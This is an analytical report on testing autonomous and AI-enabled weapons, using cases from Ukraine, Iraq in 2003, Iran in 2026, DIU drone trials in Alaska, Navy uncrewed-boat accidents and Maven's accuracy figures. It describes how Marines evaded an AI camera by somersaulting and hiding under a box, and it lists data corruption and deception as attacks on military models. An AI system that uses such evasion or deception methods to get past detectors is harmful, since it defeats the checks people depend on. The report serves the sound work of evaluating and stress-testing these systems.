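Ukraine used several methods to limit the effects of jamming. It sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing HIMARS rockets, which sometimes worked. It also asked its supporters for older, unguided cluster rockets, which jamming cannot divert and which cover a wide area, so they can hit something even when poorly aimed. Ukrainian officials said the British Storm Shadow missile performed better against jamming than weapons that relied on GPS alone, because it has two other navigation systems, one of which compares the ground with a stored map.

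These advantages may not last. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute estimated that a radio in Ukraine needs reprogramming or replacement after about three months, and that a new weapon is most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. His numbers are rough, but they suggest that if a test report takes six months to write, the radio it describes could be out of use by the time it is finished.

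In 2026 Russia seems to have restored some of the accuracy that its glide bombs had lost to Ukrainian jamming. Journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua compared satellite images of bomb craters from two parts of the front. Slovo i Dilo's *Российские УАБы в 2026 году стали значительно точнее и устойчивее к РЭБ* (2026) and UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* describe the analysis. The journalists attributed the improvement mainly to new antennas that help the bomb's receiver separate satellite signals from jamming. Early versions had four elements, and Russia now widely uses versions with 16.

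Since the journalists did not know what the Russians were aiming at, they measured accuracy indirectly. Ukrainian troops shelter in the belts of trees between open fields, so accurate bombs should fall outside the fields more often than bombs scattered at random. Near Selydove on 11 June 2025, the journalists counted 704 craters. Of these, 285 were outside the fields, 1.3 times as many as random scatter would produce. Further south, between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from almost 2 to about 3.5.

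The ratio depends on the landscape as well as the bombs. The 2025 figures imply that about 31 per cent of the area lay outside the fields, so the ratio there could not have exceeded about 3.2 even if every bomb had landed on that land. The 2026 ratio was 3.5, so the 2026 area must have had less land outside the fields, which inflates its ratio. If that share was 10 per cent, and in both areas 14 per cent of bombs hit the tree belts on purpose while the rest fell at random, the ratio would be 1.3 in the 2025 area and about 2.3 in the 2026 area, with no change in accuracy. To reach 3.5, the share of bombs that hit the tree belts on purpose would have to double to about 28 per cent.

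The Texty.org.ua analysis is therefore reasonable evidence that accuracy improved, but a poor measure of how much. A Ukrainian soldier on the Zaporizhzhia front also described an improvement. He told the journalists that in 2024 and 2025 the bombs mostly fell in fields and people could go to sleep during an attack, whereas now at least four arrive at once and they are much more accurate. The journalists also found that accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, and thought Ukrainian jamming might be catching up. Another possible explanation is that there were fewer trees left to hit, because the bombing destroyed nearly all the tree belts in the area.

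Russia is adding other ways to navigate to its attack drones too. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, a version of the jet-powered Geran-4 that Russia began using in autumn 2026 compares camera images with stored pictures to stay on its route. It also has a magnetic sensor that reduces the drift in its inertial navigation. Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs* lists these components, which show what the designers were worried about, but it gives no hit rates.

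Following a route from pictures is also different from automatic terminal guidance, which keeps a drone on a marked target if jamming breaks the radio link. Controlling the drone through an optical fibre that it unwinds as it flies also avoids such jamming. Neither method helps a recognition model detect targets through a camouflage net. To measure the benefit of either method, testers would need to fly the same drone with and without it, against the same targets and under the same jamming.

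The Army once proposed versions of Excalibur that would find vehicles and tell them apart on their own. In its 2008 report, the test office warned that earlier attempts at such shells had succeeded against fully exposed targets but had consistently failed when the targets used countermeasures. Those results came from development, not war, but they concern target recognition, which an autonomous weapon needs and GPS guidance does not provide.

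### Patriot and friendly aircraft in 2003

An automated weapon can fail badly without any interference from the enemy. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units fired on two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, set up a task force to examine the system's performance. Its unclassified summary (Defense Science Board, 2005) gives no indication that Iraqi forces had jammed or deceived Patriot, so the case is evidence about crowded and unfamiliar conditions rather than hostile interference.

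Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, although units could defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar. The task force found that Patriot did its main job well. Units engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected, with eight successes and one probable success. In the friendly-fire incidents, the system classified one aircraft as an incoming ballistic missile and the other as a missile attacking the radar.

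The task force thought Patriot's software, displays and procedures were poorly suited to the conditions. Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when people may have only seconds to respond. In Iraq, though, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one.

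When friendly flights so greatly outnumber missiles, even a very good classifier can produce a worrying number of false alarms. Suppose it detects all nine missiles but mistakes one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It will raise about four false alarms among 41,000 flights, so almost a third of its 13 alerts will be for friendly aircraft. In a trial with nine missiles and a hundred friendly flights, the same classifier would probably make no mistakes. That trial would give a crew good reason to trust the classifier under those conditions, but not over Iraq.

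Each flight could also pass several Patriot units. The task force estimated that units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown. To be 95 per cent confident that errors occur less than once in a million observations, testers would need about three million observations without an error. No live trial could provide that many, although simulation and recordings of real air traffic might help.

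Other parts of the system should have caught these errors. Military aircraft carry transponders that identify them as friendly by replying to a coded radio signal. The task force found that this equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises before the war, and was "puzzled" that nobody had won enough support to fix it. Patriot units also had weak links to other radars and sometimes even to their own battalion headquarters, so a crew unsure about a target might have had nobody to ask.

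US Central Command, which ran the campaign, gave a narrower explanation for the shooting down of the Tornado. It blamed a faulty transponder on the aircraft and said the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*. Both accounts could be right. But if a crew can follow the procedures and still shoot down a friendly aircraft because its transponder has failed, the procedures rely too heavily on the transponder.

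Soon after the invasion, *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* in the Los Angeles Times reported critics' concerns that the system was too complex and too poorly tested to use. The military replied that it had spent $3 billion on improvements since the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Science Board's summary does not list inadequate testing among the main shortfalls. It proposes fixing the transponder system, connecting the units better and giving operators more control. More human control may slow the response to a heavy missile attack, but the task force recommended it while expecting future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at once.

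### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States first used LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone, in combat in February 2026, according to *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026). American engineers had copied it from Iran's Shahed-136. Several people have since claimed that Iran has brought LUCAS drones down, but the evidence that Iran jammed them is weak.

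In July the Russian Telegram channel Voennaya Khronika suggested that an unknown jamming system had defeated LUCAS drones near the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. Lenta.ru's *В России допустили работу «приличного комплекса РЭБ» в Иране* (2026) repeated the claim. The channel pointed to photographs in which some of the drones were in excellent condition. A drone could land more or less intact after jamming, but also after an engine failure or running out of fuel, so the photographs alone don't show that jamming was the cause.

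Iran's army said in October that it had shot down another LUCAS over Bandar Abbas, and Iranian state television published a picture of what it described as the wreckage. The United States had not confirmed the loss when DeCamp (2026) wrote *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*. Even if the claim is true, it is not evidence of jamming, because a missile can hit a drone that is working properly.

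The campaign also included a serious misidentification. On the night of 1 to 2 March, three American F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. Central Command first said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake, as JNS reported in *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says*. Later reports suggested that a piloted Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the area, according to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. Officials had not confirmed this either. If it is correct, a pilot made the mistake, so this was not a repeat of Patriot's problem in 2003, and the case is better evidence of the dangers of crowded airspace than of the dangers of autonomy.

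In another attack, early in the war, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers in Kuwait. An Army investigation found that the drone had evaded American defences, an official told the Associated Press (*Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses*, MPR News, 2026). The attack exposed a weakness in those defences, but not in an American autonomous weapon. The Army's report is nearly 400 pages long, but the copy CBS News obtained is heavily redacted (*Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*).

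None of these accounts shows either that jamming, spoofing or a software error defeated an autonomous or AI-enabled American weapon in Iran, or that American weapons were immune. Iran might keep a successful method secret so that it can use it again, and the United States might do the same so that other countries don't copy it.

### Would a better test have found the fault?

Ukraine and Iraq provide good evidence that a weapon can perform well in some conditions and badly in others. Showing that a better test would have found the problem is much harder, and showing that anyone would have fixed it is harder still. In both cases, somebody knew about the weakness, but it was not fixed in time. Exercises had already exposed the weakness in the transponders that failed in 2003, and a senior American defence official told the Post that the Pentagon had expected Russian electronic warfare to defeat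 some precision munitions.

A test could also have missed the fault. If the Army had tried GLSDB against the kind of jamming that Excalibur passed, GLSDB might have passed too and then failed in Ukraine. To find the fault, testers would have needed to know roughly what Russia could do by 2024 and to use crews with training similar to that of the Ukrainians. Even without that knowledge of Russia, they might have found the problems with launching the bomb from the ground.

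People who describe failures in war usually want something. Ukraine's military command shared its assessments in the hope of getting better weapons, and officials discussed them with journalists to draw attention to that need, so they had a reason to stress the worst results. The American official who denied that bureaucracy had slowed the repairs said that some solutions arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples. These incentives don't prove that anyone was wrong, but a figure based on a count deserves more weight than a phrase such as "completely ineffective".

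Reports of success need the same caution. After the 1991 Gulf War, congressional and independent analysts concluded that Patriot might have missed every Scud missile it fired at, the Los Angeles Times reported in 2003. Failures can also go uncounted when nobody sees them. If a drone disappears 30 kilometres behind enemy lines, its owner may be unable to tell whether the cause was jamming, gunfire or a broken fuel pump.

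Even for the Excalibur study, which covered nearly 3,000 shells, the published figures give the month in which shells missed but not the strength of the jamming they flew through. A battery commander who knew only that the shell hit 6 per cent of the time in August would probably stop using it everywhere, rather than keep it for parts of the front where the jamming was weak enough for it to work.

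## What have trials before combat found, and what have they missed?

In a trial, testers can record how strong the jamming was and fly the same weapon again without it, both of which are nearly impossible in a war. Trials of autonomous and AI-enabled systems have exposed some weaknesses that appeared only when people tried to defeat the system. They have also found many ordinary software faults that appeared with no enemy involved. Some trials were too easy to reveal much.

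### Eight Marines and a robot

DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a system to warn an infantry squad in a city when people approached. To train the system, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, the organisers turned the exercise into a game, which any Marine could win by touching the system without being detected.

An AI security camera failed to detect any of eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. Phil Root of DARPA told the story to Paul Scharre for his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts it.

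The model had learned to recognize people by how they look when walking, so the Marines avoided detection by somersaulting and hiding under boxes. If the engineers had spent the seventh day testing it on more ordinary walking, it might well have scored highly, and they would not have discovered these weaknesses. They could have drawn up their own list of tricks to test, but they probably would not have thought of somersaults.

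The result is informative even with only eight attempts, because if the system had a one-in-three chance of spotting each Marine, all eight would get past it only about 4 per cent of the time. This assumes the attempts were independent, although two of the Marines shared a box. The Marines had also spent six days with the system, which is longer than most enemies would get.

Scharre cautioned that the result did not show what AI could do by 2023. A detector trained on far more varied images would probably recognise a somersaulting man today. The engineers could still find out what their current detector misses in the same way, by giving people a reason to beat it and letting them choose how.

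### Attack drones and old jammers in Alaska

In late June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, spent four days testing attack drones near Fort Wainwright in Alaska. The trial was part of Artemis, DIU's search for cheap, long-range drones that could find and hit a target while an enemy jammed their navigation and communications. Congress had provided about $16 million, and DIU put four companies on contract within seven months. AeroVironment and Dragoon, an Arizona startup, brought drones to Alaska, while two Ukrainian firms were to test theirs in Ukraine. Soldiers from the Army's 11th Airborne Division did the jamming.

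Neither drone performed well under jamming, according to Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025), whose reporter watched the trial. On the second day, AeroVironment's drone repeatedly failed to find its target and then crashed into a hill. It narrowly missed a group of soldiers with jamming equipment, according to Stockman's New York Times report, *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any*. One of the company's drones hit a target with the help of GPS, but the prototype, whose navigation was supposed to work without satellites, never hit anything once the soldiers had blocked its GPS.

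Dragoon's drones had engine trouble and then navigation trouble. One flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. On the final day another recognised an M113 armoured personnel carrier and dived into it, which counted as a success even though it was the wrong target. That is a fair way to judge whether the software can recognise an armoured vehicle and steer into it, but a much less fair way to judge whether a commander could use the drone near friendly vehicles.

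Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, said it was too early to say why the drones had done badly, because jamming and software bugs can interact in complicated ways. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025) reported that five companies took part, some of them testing radios, and that most were flying their systems outside a laboratory for the first time. The best evidence that jamming mattered is the comparison between AeroVironment's flights with and without GPS, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of flights. By chance alone, a drone that normally hits half the time would miss every time in about one of every 16 sets of four attempts.

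The soldiers set up six tall jammers on a mountaintop to drown out the drone operators' signals, but at first these had hardly any effect. Newer equipment that some soldiers carried in backpacks did no better. Nobody tried the "drone-buster", a large gun-shaped device, because, as one man said, "That thing never worked."

Much of the soldiers' jamming equipment was more than 20 years old and designed for Iraq and Afghanistan. Modern jammers use software to change frequency quickly. A 2021 National Academies study had already found that most American tests used old threat systems. By the end of the second day the soldiers were doing somewhat better, partly because they had stopped attacking the control links and started jamming satellite navigation, which suited their equipment better. By the fourth day they had found that a suitcase-sized box called a Magpie worked particularly well.

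A drone's failure under weak jamming is more informative than its success. A drone that 20-year-old equipment can throw off course will probably also fail against newer equipment, but one that survives may still fail against a modern Russian jammer. In Alaska, a small quadcopter called the Archer hovered about 10 feet above the soldiers' heads, and its radio changed frequency each time they tried to jam it. Its maker, Neros, has an office in Ukraine and was supplying thousands of drones there, so it may know a good deal about current Russian jamming. But the Alaska test showed only that the Archer could escape the jammers the soldiers had.

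The trial also tested the soldiers. If American troops could barely disturb a $2,000 American quadcopter, they might struggle to stop an enemy's. The division and DIU later held another event in Alaska, where soldiers and manufacturers tried out jamming and counter-drone equipment (Roth, 2025, *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska*).

The Alaska trial was not an operational test, because the drones were experimental prototypes and the manufacturers launched them. DIU expected failures and wanted to see whether the companies could return the next day with something better, which they did to some extent. DIU also hoped good results would persuade one of the services to buy the drones. It had been looking for a partner since the previous year and still had none when the trial ended.

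### Boats that failed without an enemy

Between May and July 2025, the Navy's uncrewed boats had three serious failures during exercises and tests. Nobody has attributed any of them to jamming or deception.

In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats running Lattice, software made by the defence company Anduril, when some of them rejected their instructions and shut themselves down to idle. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reported that more than a dozen stopped. Crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. Idling is probably a sensible response for a boat that can't interpret its instructions, but a dozen idle boats are also a hazard to everyone else in the exercise.

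In their follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety violations and said Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) revealed the report, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* reproduces part of the article.

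The second failure happened on 23 June in a California harbour. A support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out to sea when the uncrewed boat's engine came on. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but would not say whether a person or a technical fault had caused it.

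The journalist Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in her book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that released a safety lock, which allowed the boat to switch into autonomous mode. In that mode, the software required the boat to stay 80 metres from every other object. The rule is reasonable on the open sea, but a boat on a tow rope shorter than 80 metres can't keep that distance from the vessel towing it. This may explain why the boat sped up, slowed down and crossed from side to side, but it doesn't explain why the boat later turned back towards the support boat.

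The captain had no way to take control. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently. L3Harris, which supplied the autonomy software, said the operator did not work for the company.

In July, two boats, built by Saronic and BlackSea, collided during another test off California. One had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, the other hit the stalled boat from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) quoted a person with direct knowledge who attributed both the capsizing and the collision to software failures and human error. One problem was that communication broke down between the boats' own systems and the outside companies' autonomy software. DIU then indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth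 nearly $20 million.

These failures are good evidence for testing boats with the people who will operate them. The engineers who wrote the 80-metre rule may not have considered tow ropes, and a careful check of the software alone might have confirmed that it followed the rule. The failures are little guide to how the boats would cope with an enemy. If testers jammed boats that still stop by themselves, they would struggle to separate the effects of the jamming from those of the bugs, as they did in Alaska. There is a case for making sure the boats can leave the harbour reliably before jamming them, as long as the jamming tests still happen.

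### Anduril's defence of failure

Two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests in November 2025. The first nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground after a plane released it over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The second spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. An Air Force summary recorded both crashes, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*.

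An Anduril spokesperson called the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that failure was a natural and intentional part of testing. The company wrote in a blog post that "we do fail … a lot" and that more than 200 engineers ran thousands of tests a year at six sites. The post, which Chomsky quotes at length in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, describes how engineers found a software problem that made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously. They stopped, fixed it and flew the drone successfully two days later. Anduril also said it had corrected the software fault behind the towed boats before testing resumed.

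In developmental testing, most prototypes fall short of what their makers hope. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) reports that when the Pentagon field-tested 23 projects under an earlier experimental scheme, only nine proved mature enough to move on to the services. If a company never reported a failure, buyers would have good reason to suspect that its tests were too easy. Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty* similarly argues that Anduril is doing very well if the worst complaint is that its products sometimes fail in testing.

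The defence is weaker for Altius, because Anduril already sells it, has described it as battle-ready and says it has sent hundreds to Ukraine since 2022. A crash might mean that engineers were pushing a new version beyond its limits, or that the version troops already have contains a fault. Buyers need to know which, but the Air Force declined to give details.

Judging Altius's crash record also requires knowing the number of flights. Anduril said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no results, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. Two crashes in 2,000 hours would be a good record for a small drone, but two in the last 20 launches would be alarming.

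Anduril's tests also seem to have missed an important weakness in its Ghost reconnaissance drone, which struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine early in the war. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and jamming of satellite navigation could ruin a flight plan. Anduril replied that everyone was having problems with jamming at the time. It redesigned the drone as the Ghost X and says the new model has since met standards in the US government's electronic warfare tests.

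A model of Anduril's Ghost drone spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor problem and said it had fixed it. That repair doesn't show whether the drone can withstand jamming, and a jamming test might never have revealed the rotor problem. Thousands of flights without interference can therefore make a drone more reliable while leaving its main weakness uncorrected.

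### Maven's 60 per cent

Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. It is now software that combines many kinds of intelligence on a map, which people use to choose targets. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven had correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. Much of the training data showed deserts, and the success rate fell in other surroundings, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarised Bloomberg's report.

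These figures are old, and the models have almost certainly changed since, but a 2026 article in War on the Rocks described them as the most recent public test data. According to the article, the Pentagon has no independent benchmark to measure whether the gap has narrowed, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether people still outperform the models. Meanwhile, Maven has become much more important. US Central Command used it with the language model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

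Out of 100 vehicles, the software in those tests would have missed or misidentified about 40 and the analysts about 16. The Army could use both. If their mistakes were independent, they would both fail on the same vehicle only about 6 times in 100. But if the software failed on every vehicle that the analysts got wrong, using both would be no more accurate than using the analysts alone. So the Army would also need to know how accurate they are together, and whether analysts in a hurry simply accept what the software marks.

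The two percentages also don't measure false alarms. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that when special operators tried Maven in Somalia early in the project, more than half of its detections were wrong. That figure shouldn't be compared directly with the later 60 per cent, because it measures how many of the software's alerts were wrong, while the 60 per cent appears to measure how many real objects it identified. A model can improve on one measure by getting worse on the other. For example, if it labels objects as trucks more readily, it may miss fewer trucks but raise more false alarms.

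Unfamiliar surroundings caused trouble in Ukraine too. When the Americans first used Maven there in 2022, it had not been adapted to snow or to tanks, and engineers had to collect new images and retrain it, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview whose transcript was machine-made. A good score on desert images would have been a poor guide to how much retraining Maven needed.

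Putting such models on the drones has proved harder. In the same interview, Manson said automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones she investigated. Engineers had adapted Maven's models using a huge amount of data on Chinese ships. The models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was shown this in the summer of 2025. But late deliveries, disputes between offices and the difficulty of fitting the models to many types of drone held the work back.

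### Demonstrations and tests

A weapon that works only sometimes can still succeed in a demonstration. The seller or the office responsible for the programme usually chooses the place, weather, target and start time. In a test, somebody else chooses the conditions and decides beforehand what will count as success. The difference can be hard to see on video because the same drone can take part in both on the same range.

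Suppose an army is choosing between two drones that both hit 95 per cent of the time without jamming. Under jamming, one hits 80 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. If each seller arranges ten flights without jamming, both drones will probably hit nine or ten times, and the army won't learn which to buy. If the army jams each drone's ten flights instead, the better drone has about an 88 per cent chance of hitting at least seven times, and the weaker one about 1 per cent.

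A seller can also choose which flights the buyer sees. If a drone works half the time, a company that films five flights has a 97 per cent chance of recording at least one success, and it can publish only that one. This can happen without anyone cheating, because engineers naturally rehearse before an important visitor arrives and postpone the flight if it rains.

In April 2025, before the boats failed, the Navy office buying them praised a demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's vessels, calling it "a major step forward in advancing maritime autonomy". BlackSea boats were later involved in both the June capsizing and the July collision. The demonstration's success may have been genuine, and Reuters did not establish that the same software was to blame. But a boat that performs well in a demonstration at sea can still be dangerous in a harbour, when it is under tow and someone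 on the dock sends the wrong command.

Reports of more recent successes need to be read with the same care. Anduril's Altius-600M hit its target every time in live-fire tests at sea in Taiwan, according to OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry gives neither the number of shots nor any sign of jamming. If the tests had only three shots, a drone that hits 70 per cent of the time would have about a one in three chance of a perfect score.

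In another 2026 exercise, a swarm of drones sank the retired American frigate *Simpson*. The exercise showed that the ships that launch such drones had nobody assigned to coordinate the drones, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). But an empty frigate can't jam the drones, release decoys or turn away, unless other units in the exercise do some of this for it.

Simulations can also miss how pilots will react to a system in a real aircraft. DARPA developed dogfighting software that easily beat a human pilot in a digital simulation. The agency then tested it in a real fighter, with an experienced test pilot on board who could switch it off and take over. Pilots kept switching it off, often because of the same unusual manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation, as Josh Wallin of CNAS explained in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* (Air & Space Forces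 Magazine).

Those manoeuvres may win dogfights, as the simulation indicated, but it did not account for their effect on the person aboard. Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) recommends that developers work with operators from early in a programme, when changes are cheaper, and make the software's choices easier for operators to understand.

Demonstrations are still useful because they cost much less than full tests and can show that something is possible, which matters when a technology is new. A failure at one is unusually informative, because the seller had every chance to avoid it. The Navy's July test was meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats, so the collision is more worrying than the same accident would be in routine use.

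The Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. It missed the deadline and has not reported the projects' status, according to War on the Rocks. The delay could mean the systems don't work yet, or the staff needed to arrange the demonstrations are short of time, money or computers.

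## How is a weapon tested against an opponent who adapts?

The soldiers in Alaska got better at jamming over four days. A real enemy would learn too, so testers need to let the opposing side experiment. But if that side does something different on every flight, testers can't compare the flights. A good test plan therefore includes some flights under fixed conditions and others in which the opponent can do what it likes.

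In December 2024 the Department of Defense issued manual 5000.101, which sets out procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, such as photographs with each vehicle named. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, guided by rewards, until methods for testing them mature. The manual would therefore cover a drone's target recognition, but not evasive manoeuvres it had learned through reinforcement learning in a simulator.

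### The mission and the operating envelope

Testers begin by writing down what the weapon is for and the conditions in which its makers claim it works. The invented attack drone's mission might be to stop armoured vehicles up to ten kilometres from an infantry company. Its operating envelope might include day and night, farmland and light forest, and certain strengths of jamming, but exclude snow because the model's training data contained none.

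The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.100* (2024), a manual on test planning, requires planners to describe the mission, the users, where they will fight and the threats they will face. Planners must also compare the new system with any related older one. For example, a company of soldiers that already has artillery needs this comparison to decide when to use a new drone.

A badly written requirement can make a test useless. The Department of Defense's advisory *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists requirements that are too broad, too narrow or untestable among the main difficulties. For example, no trial could show that a drone recognises targets "in all conditions". Showing that it recognises one type of tank at noon on one range would be easy, but of little use to soldiers in combat. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial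 Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that a requirement should be testable in practice as well as in principle.

A few test flights should deliberately put the drone in conditions it isn't expected to handle. The Department of Defense wants testers to find out whether users can predict what a system will do when it goes beyond its expected performance. Over snow, for example, the drone might warn the crew that it can't identify anything, or it might classify a snow-covered tractor as a target with high confidence and attack it. The crew needs to know which it will do, even if nobody plans to use the drone in winter.

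Testers also have to know which parts of the weapon contain a learned model, and they can't always rely on the programme office to tell them. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that the Pentagon's AI centre asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI. None replied, although the centre itself had counted several hundred that did. CNAS recommends looking for the characteristics that make a system hard to test, instead of relying on broad definitions of AI or on what companies and programme offices report. It also recommends that contracts require disclosure of which parts use AI techniques that raise new testing concerns.

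### Choosing the threats

Testers then decide what the opponent will do. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.99* (2024), a manual on survivability and lethality, requires operational testers to represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". For the drone, the most likely might be that the enemy jams the control link and hangs nets over its vehicles, while the most dangerous might be that it supplies a false satellite position that sends the drone towards friendly troops.

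Planners must use intelligence to choose which threats to test against. The Department of Defense says they must justify their choices and refer to a validated threat report. They must also consider threats in combination, since a drone might cope with jamming or decoys alone but not with both. The department counts attacks on the model itself among the threats, including corrupting its data, deceiving it, and querying it to learn how it behaves.

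Testers rarely own the enemy's equipment, so they use substitutes and must describe how these fall short. In Alaska, for example, much of the jamming equipment was more than 20 years old. Validation also takes time, so an approved threat report may describe methods that the enemy has already replaced. The Department of Defense's general instruction on operational testing, *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), directs programme managers to concentrate on emerging and projected threats, but someone still has to guess what those will be.

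CNAS recommends giving testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, possibly including shared models of enemy threats, so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. This would save money and make results easier to compare. But a mistake in a shared threat model could affect every weapon tested with it, so it would be wise to keep some trials without that model.

### Measuring success and harm

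The best measure of success is usually close to the mission itself, such as the share of sorties in which the drone stops the vehicle it was sent to stop. Testers need to measure harm separately, because in a combined score a high hit rate could hide an attack on an ambulance. They should count attacks on decoys, friendly vehicles and civilian vehicles, and record what the drone does after it loses its link. They need to read the two measures together, because a drone that turned back every time it was unsure would score perfectly on harm but be useless.

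The Department of Defense requires plans to include measures of the model, among them precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that it detects. Imagine a range with 50 real vehicles and 30 decoys, where the model marks 40 of the vehicles and 20 of the decoys as targets:

Recall = 40 / 50 = 80 per cent

Precision = 40 / (40 + 20) = about 67 per cent

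These figures help engineers, but they don't show whether the drone reached any of the vehicles. Precision also treats all false detections alike, although attacking a plywood tank wastes a munition and attacking a school bus kills children. The manual therefore calls for other measures, including how often the system did things it was not supposed to do, how quickly it responded, and what consequences its errors could have.

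It also requires testers to consider the Department's five ethical principles for AI, which are hard to measure as written. CNAS wants the offices responsible for these principles to work with engineers on measures that testers can apply, and to share examples of good practice. One principle is that a system should be "governable", which partly means that people can switch it off when it does something unintended. For the drone, testers could order the crew to call off 20 attacks at different distances from the target, then record how many attacks stopped and how many seconds each took to stop.

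### Setting the pass mark first

Testers should set the pass mark before the first flight. For the hypothetical drone, they might require hits in at least 60 per cent of sorties without interference and at least 40 per cent under weak jamming, because the company's artillery already achieves 40 per cent. They might also fail the drone if it attacks a single friendly vehicle. A drone that meets this last requirement could still attack its own side later, since a rare error may not appear in a small number of flights.

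People who choose the pass mark after seeing the results can easily persuade themselves that a disappointing flight was good enough. In Alaska, a drone dived into the wrong armoured vehicle and the organisers counted it as a success. That is reasonable if they had agreed beforehand that any armoured vehicle would do, but the dive is much weaker evidence if they agreed it afterwards.

The Department of Defense requires planners to link each purchasing decision to the criteria a system must meet first. Once a test has begun, the test leader must record and sign any changes to the plan, and the test office must normally agree to them if the programme is on its oversight list. If required data are lost or never collected, the test is incomplete unless the office waives the requirement. This rule makes it harder to use a camera failure as a reason to discard a flight that went badly.

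CNAS recommends that programme offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators, partly because ideas about how to use the weapon change. Programmes can do this and still fix the pass mark for each trial if they revise the criteria only between trials. If crews discover in the spring trial that a drone arriving after ten minutes is too late, planners can add a time limit for the autumn trial, but they shouldn't rescore the spring flights against it.

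### From stored images to live flights

Testing the model alone is cheap, so testers usually do it before they fly anything. The Department of Defense requires them to keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The set must include familiar examples, new ones and some erroneous inputs. A "trusted agent" helps testers build and protect it. If developers could see the test images, they might keep adjusting the model until it did well on those images but not necessarily on others.

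Even with good data, a test result applies only to the model the testers examined. Training the same software twice on the same examples can produce two different models. Engineers may also compress a model to fit the drone's small computer, and the manual tells testers to consider how compression affects the model. A recogniser that scored well on a large office computer could do worse on the drone.

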